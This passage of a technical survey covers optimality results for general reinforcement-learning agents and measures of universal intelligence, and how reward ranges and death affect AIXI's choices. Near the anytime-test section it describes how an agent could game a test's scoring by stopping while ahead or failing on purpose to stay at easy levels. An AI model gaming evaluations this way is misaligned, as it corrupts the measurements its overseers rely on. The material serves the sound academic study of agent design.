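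A wrong hypothesis can make the agent's value fall short of optimal by more than a tolerated gap only during the last effective horizon before observations contradict it. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerated gap of 0.01, the effective horizon is about 90 steps. With ten environments, the shortfall therefore exceeds the tolerance at fewer than 10 · 90 = 900 steps, an explicit bound that few results about general environments provide.

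If the environments involve chance, the percepts may never contradict a false hypothesis. The agent then drops an environment once the probability of the observed percepts under it falls below z times their probability under the best-fitting environment. With N environments, the agent keeps the true one forever with a probability of at least 1 − z · (N − 1), or 99.1 per cent for N = 10 and z = 0.001. If it does, the gap eventually stays below any given ε.

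Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to some infinite classes, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. These classes are compact, so finitely many representatives come close to every member, and an agent that considers only these representatives can get within any chosen distance of the optimum. No finite set of representatives comes close to every member of the class of all computable environments. This class includes environments that unlock a hidden reward at step 1,000, at step 1,001 and so on, so an optimistic agent may never run out of promising hypotheses to test.

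### BayesExp

Lattimore's agent BayesExp usually acts as the Bayesian agent would, but explores when there is something to learn. It measures how much there is to learn by *expected information gain*, the amount by which it expects future percepts to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Information gain differs from surprise. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss is unpredictable but gives it no information about the environment.

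BayesExp uses a threshold εₜ that slowly shrinks to 0. At each decision, it takes the effective horizon that covers all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight and finds the plan with the highest expected information gain over that period. If the gain exceeds εₜ, the agent follows the plan for the whole period. Otherwise, it takes one step as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The agent therefore plans long exploratory action sequences instead of relying on random choices to produce them.

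Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal, with probability 1, in any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. The proof assumes that the horizon never shrinks and that the length of an exploration period divided by εₜ becomes negligible compared with t. If the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, say b bits, it can expect only about b/εₜ periods that each yield more than εₜ bits. Their total length is therefore about b/εₜ times the length of one period, which the second assumption makes negligible compared with t.

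For γ = 0.95 and εₜ = 1/√t, a period lasts 135 steps at step one million, and dividing by εₜ gives 13.5 per cent of t. By step ten billion, this falls to 0.2 per cent. Suitable thresholds exist for any horizon that grows more slowly than t. Lattimore also showed that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal for other horizons, so the two results largely settle the classification he and Hutter left open in 2011.

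### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, a bandit method from 1933, explores without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights. For one effective horizon, it follows the policy that is optimal in that environment, and then it draws again. In the bandit example, each draw has a probability of 0.05 of picking the case in which B gives 1, so on average the agent first tries B at the 20th draw.

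Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that this agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean* in any countable class of environments, meaning its expected gap goes to 0. Because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to convergence in probability, where the chance of a gap larger than any given positive ε goes to 0. The theorem holds however fast the horizon grows.

Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups:

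- In some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm.
- Others promise more than the true environment can give. If the agent draws one and follows its policy, the rewards are lower than predicted, and the environment loses weight.
- The rest promise too little. Their own policies may never expose the error, but the agent also draws from the harmless group, and the rewards are then higher than these environments predict.

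The true environment belongs to the harmless group and keeps a positive weight, so the agent never stops drawing from that group. When rewards involve chance, this argument is only an intuition, because bad luck can also make rewards lower than predicted. The full proof uses different tools.

The agent is not strongly optimal. In a counterexample with geometric discounting, the agent earns 1/2 per step, but two exploratory actions in a row might lead to a higher reward. After taking the first, it has to take the second, because it is committed to the policy it drew. Turning back at that point would be better by (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.024 for γ = 0.95. The agent makes such attempts infinitely often, so the gap does not converge to 0 with probability 1. Leike expects that drawing a new environment at every step would solve this for some discounts, but considers it very inefficient.

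An agent that eventually becomes optimal can also earn much less at the start. Suppose one arm always gives 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. With γ = 0.95, a Bayesian agent takes the 0.99 forever. Thompson sampling tries the unknown arms, and even if it drew again at every step, its policy's initial value would be only about 0.2. It eventually earns 0.01 more per step than the Bayesian agent, but discounted to step 1, that gain is much smaller than the early loss.

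Neither convergence in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. Consider an agent with a quadratic discount that tests an inferior action from step t to step 2t. As calculated earlier, each such test leaves the average gap at 1/16 or more. If the agent starts a test with probability 1/n between steps 2^n and 2^(n+1), it makes infinitely many tests with probability 1, because the sum of 1/n is infinite, and so it is not weakly optimal. But the chance that a test is under way goes to 0 over time, and so does the expected gap, so the agent converges in mean. Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

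### How randomised agents avoid the 2011 theorem

The 2011 theorem against strong optimality covers only deterministic policies, so it does not contradict Thompson sampling's guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the same restriction applies to the negative result for quadratic discounting.

If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the expected gap equals the gap, so convergence in mean would be strong optimality, which the theorem rules out. Thompson sampling, however, never stops testing, so a reward cannot be placed after the last test. As long as an environment with an unlocked reward has weight w and the agent has not tested it, every draw selects it with a probability of at least w. Each test eliminates the environments whose reward should have been available by then. The remaining environments have less and less total weight, so tests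 become rarer.

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), introduced by Cohen, Catt and Hutter in 2019, achieves strong optimality. It explores at random, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. If the effective horizon is bounded, the gap between Inq's value and the optimal value goes to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. Inq therefore has a stronger guarantee than Thompson sampling, but for fewer discounts.

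### A model-free agent

All these agents reason about which environment they are in, but Kim and Lee showed in 2026 that an agent can come close to strong optimality without any model of its environment. Their agent, AIQI, uses the history to predict its discounted reward over the next H steps for each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random.

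The main technical difficulty is that the agent learns the true total discounted reward for a step only H steps later. AIQI therefore adds these totals to its record only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, and uses N separate Bayesian mixtures as predictors, one for each position in this cycle.

AIQI satisfies *strong asymptotic ε-optimality*, meaning that, for a margin ε fixed in advance, the gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the theorem requires the agent to explore randomly on at most one step in 2,000 and to predict 149 steps ahead with a cycle of at least 226 steps. A margin remains because the agent never stops exploring.

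The result assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that each mixture includes the correct prediction of the agent's rewards. That prediction depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy the grain-of-truth condition with a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle.

The theorem holds for geometric discounts and, more generally, for discounts whose weights eventually shrink by at least some fixed factor at every step. This keeps the effective horizon bounded, so a single H is always long enough. The quadratic discount does not qualify, because the ratio of successive weights, t/(t + 2), approaches 1.

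AIQI is not self-optimising, as Kim and Lee show with a counterexample. In each episode, an agent that chooses action 1 throughout gets a reward of 1 at the end. If it starts with action 1 but deviates later, it gets 0, and if it starts with any other action, it gets a small reward, say 0.2. Suppose that the policy in control so far, after starting with action 1, has kept choosing it to the end only one time in ten. AIQI learns from this history that starting with action 1 yields 0.1 on average, so when it takes over, it prefers the 0.2. The estimate of 0.1 is correct for the earlier policy, but AIQI could get 1 by choosing action 1 throughout.

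### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

*Regret* measures all the reward a short-sighted agent gives up, most of which discounted value leaves out. A policy's regret after m steps is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could have earned in those steps, minus the policy's own expected total. If regret is *sublinear* in m, the average loss per step goes to 0.

No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in all computable environments. In the earlier pair of environments, where the first action decides all later rewards, a deterministic agent has regret m in one of them. The trapped agent still counts as asymptotically optimal.

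Leike excludes such cases with a *recoverability* condition. The condition compares an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the start with one that has followed any other policy and switches to the optimal one at step t. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at the switch goes to 0 as t grows, even for the worst earlier policy. In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discount weights are always positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than t. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

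The conditions on the discount rule out two problems. If some steps had little or no weight compared with later ones, the agent could waste the rewards from those steps without lowering its value much. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its time exploring.

Recoverability depends on the discount. Suppose that undoing a mistake takes 100 steps without reward, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step. For γ = 0.95, the mistake reduces the value by 99.4 per cent, however old the agent is. With the subgeometric weights e^(−√t)/√t, it reduces the value by 39 per cent at step 10,000 and by 5 per cent at step one million. A bandit is recoverable under any of these discounts because mistakes there don't need to be undone. Many environments in which the agent can always undo its mistakes are recoverable only if the horizon grows.

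Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. For example, the agent with geometric discounting that chose not to give up 100 steps of reward earns 0.5 per step forever, when it could have earned 1.

### The length of a test and the length of the horizon

The table collects the results. "Countable" means any countable class of environments, which includes the class of all computable ones.

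| Agent | Class of environments | Discount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent (Hutter) | Ergodic finite-state decision processes | Horizon grows without limit | Self-optimising, with probability 1 |
| AIXI (Orseau) | All computable | Any computable discount | Not even weakly optimal |
| Exploring policy (Lattimore and Hutter) | All deterministic computable | Geometric | Weakly optimal, with probability 1 |
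| Optimistic agent | Finite, deterministic | Geometric | Exactly optimal from some step on |
| Optimistic agent | Finite, with chance | Geometric | Gap goes to 0, with a chosen probability below 1 |
| BayesExp | Countable | Horizon grows more slowly than t | Weakly optimal, with probability 1 |
| Thompson sampling | Countable | No condition on the horizon | Gap goes to 0 in mean and in probability |
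| Inq | All computable | Bounded horizon | Strongly optimal, with probability 1 |
| AIQI | Environments that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition | Bounded horizon | Gap eventually at most ε, with probability 1 |

A growing horizon helps in Hutter's class but can hurt in the class of all computable environments, because the tests an agent needs to run differ in length between the two. In an ergodic decision process, the process determines how long the agent must explore. As the horizon grows, this fixed exploration time becomes a negligible fraction of it, and an agent that once rejected a trial because it would lose too much reward eventually finds it worthwhile.

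The class of all computable environments has no such fixed length. For any computable horizon, it contains environments with a reward that the agent can reach only through a test about as long as the horizon. Each test takes up a fixed share of the agent's life if the horizon grows in proportion to t, as it does under the quadratic discount, and a share that shrinks to 0 if the horizon grows more slowly.

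A horizon that grows without limit but more slowly than t avoids both problems. The subgeometric weights, for example, have a half-weight horizon of about 1,390 steps at step one million, or 0.14 per cent of the agent's age. With this discount, the Bayesian agent for ergodic processes is self-optimising, BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, and Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments. The guarantees for Inq and AIQI do not cover this discount, because both require a bounded horizon.

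## Reward-summable and balanced environments in measures of universal intelligence

The optimality results describe what an agent achieves in the long run. A measure of intelligence also has to rank agents that never reach the optimum, and the method it uses to keep their totals finite can change the ranking. The Legg–Hutter measure gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V^π_μ

where V^π_μ is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, without a discount. The class E contains the computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1, whatever the agent does. Such environments are *reward-summable*. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

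### Why Legg and Hutter cap the total

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One soon finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps their totals are 90 and 36, but the second agent catches up at step 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards.

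Under a geometric discount, the ranking of the two agents depends on the choice of γ. The first agent has a normalised value of 0.9 and the second has 0.2 + 0.8 · γ^80, so the second ranks higher only if γ is above about 0.9983. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this free parameter.

They point out that discounting keeps the total reward finite and determines how much each step counts. Capping each environment's total reward at 1 keeps the total finite directly. How much each step counts then becomes part of the environment, since one environment may give most of its reward at once and another may give none for a million steps.

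A common objection is that the cap is unrealistic. A game such as chess can easily respect it, but there seems to be no reason why the universe should. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and the cap would apply to this system. The agent cannot control the rewards, because it could then give itself the maximum. Legg and Hutter include the goal system in the environment for simplicity, and mention discounting as an easy way to enforce the cap.

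The cap keeps every value finite, but unlike a summable discount, it does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The waiting example is reward-summable but has no optimal policy. Legg and Hutter define the upper limit of Υ as the maximum over all agents and identify it with AIXI's score, so they assume that some agent reaches the maximum.

### Turning a discount into a cap

Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 has a reward-summable version for each computable discount. Let the discount weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … add up to 1, and let the new environment give reward γₖ · rₖ wherever the original gives rₖ. The total reward is then at most 1, and its expectation equals the original normalised value at step 1. If the weights are all positive, the agent can recover the original rewards by dividing by the weights, so it has the same information and the same best policies.

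A program for the new environment can consist of the old program, a program for the discount weights and a few fixed instructions. The complexity therefore rises by at most the complexity of the discount plus a constant, and this bound is the same for all environments. If the bound is 20 bits, the new environment has at least about a millionth of the old one's weight in the intelligence measure.

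The same task therefore enters Υ many times, in short-sighted and far-sighted versions. Nobody has to choose a discount, but the choice of universal machine determines how much each version counts, because discounts with shorter programs on that machine get more weight.

Multiplying rewards by ever smaller weights requires infinitely many reward values, but Legg and Hutter define the set of possible percepts as finite. Some of their own examples conflict with this definition. If the smallest positive reward were 0.01, a reward-summable environment could give the agent a positive reward at most 100 times. The environment can instead secretly choose one step at random, picking step k with probability γₖ, and give only that step's reward. It can show the agent the other rewards as observations. The total never exceeds 1, the expected total is the same as with the weights, and the environment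 needs no new reward values except possibly 0.

### The alternation example

One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how quickly the available reward can shrink in a capped environment. The agent repeatedly chooses *up* or *down*. At step k it receives 2^(−k) if its last two actions were different and nothing if they were the same, so the best policy is to alternate.

In their notation the environment moves first, so the reward at step k depends on the actions at steps k − 1 and k − 2. The first possible reward therefore comes at step 3, and the most an agent can receive is 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. The rewards after step 10 add up to at most 2^(−10), which is less than 0.001.

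The table compares four agents. The second column of scores uses the same game with payments of 1/(k(k + 1)), and the third gives the long-run average if every change of action pays 1.

| Agent | Payment 2^(−k) | Payment 1/(k(k + 1)) | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates from the start | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Acts at random | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Changes once, at step 2, and never again | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |
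| Repeats *up* for ten steps, then alternates forever | 0.0005 | 0.083 | 1 |

With rewards of 2^(−k), the agent that learns the rule after ten steps scores 1/256 as much as the random agent, even though it plays perfectly from then on. When the rewards fall more slowly, it gets a quarter of the maximum. Its low score comes mainly from the rapid fall in rewards, which the cap permits but does not require.

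Shrinking rewards can also mislead a simple learner. Suppose one action has a base reward of 0.4 and another 0.8, and the environment multiplies both by 2^(−k) at step k. An agent that tries the first action at step 2 and the second at step 4 receives 0.1 and then 0.05, so it may conclude that the first is better. Legg and Hutter use the alternation game to show the advantage of an agent that keeps a table of its last two actions, observations and rewards. But if the table records exact rewards, an entry containing a positive reward can never recur, because each positive reward has a different size.

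### Environments that run out of reward

Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence but left a practical test for later. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design such a test for humans, animals and machines. They wanted an examiner to be able to stop the test at any time and still get an approximate score, and they argue that the cap on total reward makes this difficult.

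They expect most of a capped total reward to arrive early, because an environment usually needs a longer description to delay its rewards. Agents would then do best by acting hastily. In a complex environment, even a very intelligent agent might score about the same as a random one, because most of the reward could be gone by the time it had worked out the rules. Averaging the reward over time doesn't help, because a total of at most 1 gives an average of at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps, and every agent's average goes to 0 as the number of steps grows.

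The bias towards early rewards is weaker than under a geometric discount. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for the right action at step k has a complexity of about K(k). For k near one million, this is at most about 29 bits, apart from a constant, so a reward at that step has a weight of roughly one in 400 million. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the weight would have more than 22,000 zeros after the decimal point.

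Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also object that simple environments dominate the score. By their rough estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95 per cent of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* similarly points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the simpler ones almost completely determine Υ. Many of these simple environments are useless for comparing agents because they give the same rewards whatever the agent does. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 afterwards satisfies the cap on total reward, but every agent gets the same score in it.

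### Requirements for a practical test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore place three conditions on the environments in their test.

The environments must be *reward-sensitive*. After any sequence of actions, the agent must have two possible continuations of at most n steps that give different total rewards. A mistake may still cause permanent harm, but the agent's later actions must still affect its reward. The waiting example fails this condition because no action affects the reward after the agent has chosen b. Draughts also fails, because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. The designer could fix this by giving a better score for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

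The environments must also react promptly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace Kolmogorov complexity with the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over the first n steps. With logarithms to base 2, a program that takes 1,024 times as long to respond as another of the same length counts as ten bits more complex, and the test selects it about a thousand times less often. Considering only the first n steps also makes this measure computable.

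Finally, the environments must be *balanced*. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random has an expected total of 0. This rules out environments biased toward positive or negative rewards. The total reward no longer has to be bounded, so the examiner can use the average reward per step. A negative reward need not be a punishment. For example, an ape might get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.

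### A random agent under both schemes

Two of their examples show the effect of balance. In the reward-summable version, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and the agent has a button for each cell. Pressing the matching button gives a reward of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. An agent that always presses the right button gets a total reward of 1. A random agent gets 1/3 on average, as does an agent that always presses the first button.

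In the balanced version, a white and a black ball appear in two of the three cells. The button under the white ball pays 1, the one under the black ball −1 and the third 0. The environment chooses with equal probability among four arrangements, which put the white ball in the first cell half the time and never put the black ball there. The average rewards are then:

- 1 for always pressing the button under the white ball
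- 1/2 for always pressing the first button
- −1/4 for always pressing the second, and likewise for the third
- 0 for pressing at random

The agent that always presses the first button now scores above chance because its habit suits this environment. In the reward-summable game, chance performance has no fixed score. A score of 0.3 is slightly below chance with three buttons but three times chance with ten. If an examiner added up positive rewards without a cap, a random agent's total would also grow with the length of the test.

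Υ combines all these chance levels. A random agent's score is positive, partly because some environments reward every agent. No program can compute this score exactly. Yet Legg and Hutter say that a random agent should have the lowest intelligence, at least among agents that don't try to do badly.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe combine these conditions in a test that adapts to the agent. It starts with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. In each round, the test picks an unused environment at the current level, lets the agent act until the time limit, and records its average reward R. It then multiplies the complexity level by 1 + R/2 and the time limit by 1.5. At level 8, for example, an R of 0.5 leads to level 10 and an R of −0.5 to level 6. The final result is the average of R over all rounds.

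Linking the change in level to the score discourages a form of cheating. If the level moved by a fixed amount, an agent could score 1 in an easy environment, fail the next one by a tiny margin to get back to the easy level, and average about 0.5 by repeating this. Under the actual rule, a score of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and the agent must score −2/3 to return to the easy level, so its average is only 1/6.

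The time limit starts low because the examiner may know nothing about the agent's speed. The limit reaches about one second after 34 rounds, which together last two seconds. An agent that needs a second for each action scores 0 in all of them. If it then averages 0.5 over the next ten rounds, which take just under two minutes, its result is 5/44, or 0.11. Speed therefore matters more in a short test than in a long one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that limits the number of steps instead of the time, so that speed doesn't affect the score.

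Averaging rewards also lets an agent cheat by stopping while it is ahead. Suppose each action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent acts quickly until its total is positive and then does nothing. With enough time, its expected average is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, although it has learned nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe address this by counting only some of the actions. If the agent takes its last action after a tenth of the available time, only the first tenth of its actions count towards the average.

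### What balance costs

Many ordinary tasks are not balanced. A random player almost always loses to a competent chess player, and a random driver soon crashes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that a designer could balance existing computer games by running random players on them repeatedly and adjusting the scores. If a random player wins a tenth of its games and a win counts as 1, a loss must count as −1/9. The penalty for losing would then differ from game to game.

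Balance is also hard to check. For complex environments, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose testing it experimentally, which can only show that a random agent's average reward is close to 0. With independent rewards of 1 and −1, the average over 10,000 steps still has a standard error of 0.01. The alternative is to generate only environments that are balanced by design, which narrows the class.

Balanced environments share a zero point but can differ in their maximum attainable reward. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, the agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid whose opposite edges are joined. Its reward is 1/(d + 1), where d is its distance to an object called Good, minus the same expression for an object called Evil. If Good always moves left, an agent can wander until it lands on Good and then follow it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this strategy earns an average close to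 1, but two cells on this grid are never more than about 5.7 apart, so no reward can exceed 0.85. A perfect agent in the ball game earns 1. An average over both environments therefore gives slightly more influence to the ball game.

### Time to learn

Another objection applies even if the rewards never run out. Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* points out that Υ counts rewards from the first step, whereas we usually let people learn a task before we judge them. Legg and Hutter had suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test. This would help an agent prepare for typical environments, but the agent would still have to learn the rules of each new one while its rewards were being counted.

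Hibbard avoids adding up rewards by testing whether an agent can learn to predict the next binary digit from an opponent that tries to be unpredictable. The agent passes if, from some step on, all its predictions are correct. In one version, the opponents are machines with a limited number of internal states, and the agent's intelligence is the largest m for which it passes against every opponent with at most m states. This m doesn't depend on how many steps the agent needs to learn, though Hibbard also records that number as a finer measure.

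This method needs neither a cap nor a discount, but it is strict. A single opponent that the agent never fully predicts limits its score, however well it does against the others, and an agent that predicts 99 per cent of an opponent's digits still fails against that opponent. Hibbard suggests that the method could instead require only a certain share of correct predictions. He also objects that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test uses finitely many environments, so it cannot distinguish between agents above some level.

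### The Legg–Veness test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Υ into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and average the agent's total rewards. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling supplies the weights and there is no need to calculate K.

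They had to give up the cap on total reward because there is no way to tell whether a random program stays within it. Running the program can show that the total has passed 1, but never that it won't do so later. They considered geometric discounting, which would have let them end a trial once the remaining rewards hardly mattered. But it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learned the most. So they instead used undiscounted rewards between −100 and 100 over trials of a fixed length.

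The programs are written in a slightly extended version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Each program has up to 1,000 computation steps to respond, and about 90 per cent of programs stay within this limit. Legg and Veness discard the others, along with programs that never read the agent's actions or never write any output.

In Legg and Veness's test, the first bit of each program determines whether the environment reverses the sign of every reward. Both values are equally likely, so a random agent has an expected score of 0. The test is balanced as a whole, but individual environments need not be. An environment that gives mostly positive rewards can be used without rescoring because its sign-reversed version is equally likely to appear. Legg and Veness also ran each program with both signs, which greatly reduced the random variation in the random agent's score and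 slightly reduced it for the other agents.

In the main experiment, they tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for each except the last, which needs much more computation. After 100,000 steps per trial, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which chooses every action by chance.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
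3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action.
4. Q(λ), a more general version of the same algorithm.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI.

Shorter trials lowered the learning agents' scores. The ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learned slowly and did relatively worse in short trials. Legg and Veness tried to adjust it to do well in shorter trials too, but their first attempts failed. Discounting produced results similar to those of shorter trials. The choice of horizon therefore changed the ranking of real programs, as it does for the two imaginary agents in the 2007 paper.

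The results were similar for tapes with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, and when the program wrote the observation before the reward. But all these variants use the same basic language, so they give little evidence about how the agents would rank under other languages. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, though an encouraging one, since BF was the first language they tried.

### Reward–punishment symmetry

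Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, apply sign reversal to Υ itself. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and keep only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. They have to require that it exists because, with negative rewards allowed, the total may not converge, for example if the rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever.

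Every environment has a *dual*, which is identical except that the sign of every reward is reversed. The dual of an agent acts as the original agent would if the sign of every reward it received were reversed. The expected total reward of a dual agent in a dual environment is therefore the negative of the original agent's in the original environment.

Suppose *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives −1/2 for the first two steps, and all later rewards are 0. A learner starts with *up*, then repeats it if the reward is positive and switches to *down* if the reward is negative.

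| Agent | Total in the environment | Total in its dual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dual of the learner | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always chooses *up* | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These sums carry over to the whole measure if each environment has the same complexity as its dual. Alexander and Hutter show how to ensure this by modifying a universal machine so that every program must start with one of two keywords, one for the usual reward signs and one for reversed signs. Changing the keyword turns a program for an environment into a program of the same length for its dual. The environment and its dual then have equal weight, so if an agent scores Υ, its dual scores −Υ.

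Any agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score under the symmetric measure must be 0. This includes random agents and agents that always repeat the same action. It would also include a chess program that uses only the board position, however well it plays, because for every environment that rewards winning there is an equally weighted one that punishes it. Such a program has a low but positive score under the original Υ.

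Rewards between 0 and 1 allow a similar symmetry if values are normalised. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes replacing each reward r with 1 − r, which turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. With a suitably symmetric prior, a random agent then scores 1/2. This substitution doesn't work for reward-summable environments, because if infinitely many rewards total at most 1, the new rewards sum to infinity, whereas reversing the sign of each reward keeps the total within its bounds.

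An agent that reliably earns punishments gets a negative score but may still be intelligent. Similarly, someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know the right answers, or at least be able to find them. Alexander and Hutter therefore regard the absolute value of Υ as an equally valid measure. It measures an agent's ability to push rewards consistently in either direction, whereas Υ measures performance.

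An owner who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent as useful as its dual by reversing the rewards. For at least one symmetric machine, however, no program can determine the sign of every agent's score, even if the program is allowed to fail when the score is 0. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether there is a symmetric machine for which a program can do so.

### Scores without a cap

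Hyperreal numbers make it possible to use undiscounted totals without requiring them to be finite. One could list all computable environments with rewards between −1 and 1 and, for each n, calculate the agent's weighted total over the first n environments and the first n steps. Each total is finite, and the sequence of totals defines a hyperreal number that could serve as the agent's score.

If one agent always earns more per step than another in some environment and both earn the same everywhere else, the first has a higher score, even if both scores are infinite. Unlike a long-run average, the score also reflects a finite loss at the beginning.

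The drawback is that even a tiny permanent advantage in one environment outweighs any finite advantage in the others. Some scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of hyperreal number system. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Each system has to treat either the odd or the even positions in a sequence as decisive, so the same behaviour scores 1 in some systems and 0 in others.

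## How reward ranges and horizons change what the agent does

The choice of horizon can make an agent wait forever or abandon its own plans. The reward range can also change behaviour. Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can change the ranking if the environment can stop producing percepts. AIXI's mixture contains many such environments.

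### Death and the sign of rewards

Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.3 at every step, or take an action after which the environment produces no more percepts. Staying has a value of 0.3. Ending the interaction has a value of 0, because the value formula adds up only the rewards that arrive, so the agent stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of staying to −0.7 but leaves the value of ending at 0, so the agent now ends the interaction.

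*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the agent dies at that step with probability 0.1. Receiving no percept amounts to death because a policy chooses an action only after a percept, so the agent never acts again.

They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. For any environment, they construct a second one by adding a "death percept" that has a reward of 0 and exactly the missing probability. Once this percept appears, it repeats forever. The second environment has no missing probability, but every policy has the same value in both because the added percepts contribute no reward. The agent therefore treats death as a reward of 0, although no designer chose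 that number.

Two theorems cover how AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, treats actions that lead to certain, immediate death. If rewards are bounded and non-negative, it avoids these actions as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Where zero lies in the reward range also affects how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose the agent has three options and a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The safe option gives a reward of 0.3 at every step. The risky option gives 0.9 at every step, but after each reward the environment has a 10 per cent chance of stopping. The third option ends the interaction immediately.

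| Amount added to every reward | Safe | Risky | End now | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.700 | −0.034 | 0 | End now |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0 | Risky |
| 1 | 1.300 | 0.655 | 0 | Safe |

A designer can remove this effect by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others, so that all three values move by the same amount.

### What AIXI learns by surviving

AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and survival biases the estimate. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its *normalised* version, which rescales the probabilities of the possible percepts at each step to add up to 1. The two environments' predictions differ only in the risk of death. Each time the agent survives a risk, the normalised version gains weight relative to the risky one.

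For example, if the risk of death is 10 per cent per step, each survived step multiplies the relative weight of the risky environment by 0.9. After 50 steps, that weight has fallen to about 1/200 of its initial value, even if the risky environment is the true one. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that.

The paper also proves that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on its actual path goes to 0. This result has little bearing on an agent that faces a constant 10 per cent risk, since that agent survives forever with probability 0. But the weights start to shift with the first risk it survives.

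The agent need not conclude that it is immortal. In another example, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about what a jump would do and can keep believing that it would be fatal.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. These would give an agent a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. The device also requires that the agent's model of the world sometimes assign a total probability below 1 to the next percept, which a practical agent's model may not do. If the total is always 1, shifting the rewards has no effect.

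### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has much to do with death. A program in the mixture may stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, in which case the missing output is no evidence about whether the world will end. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

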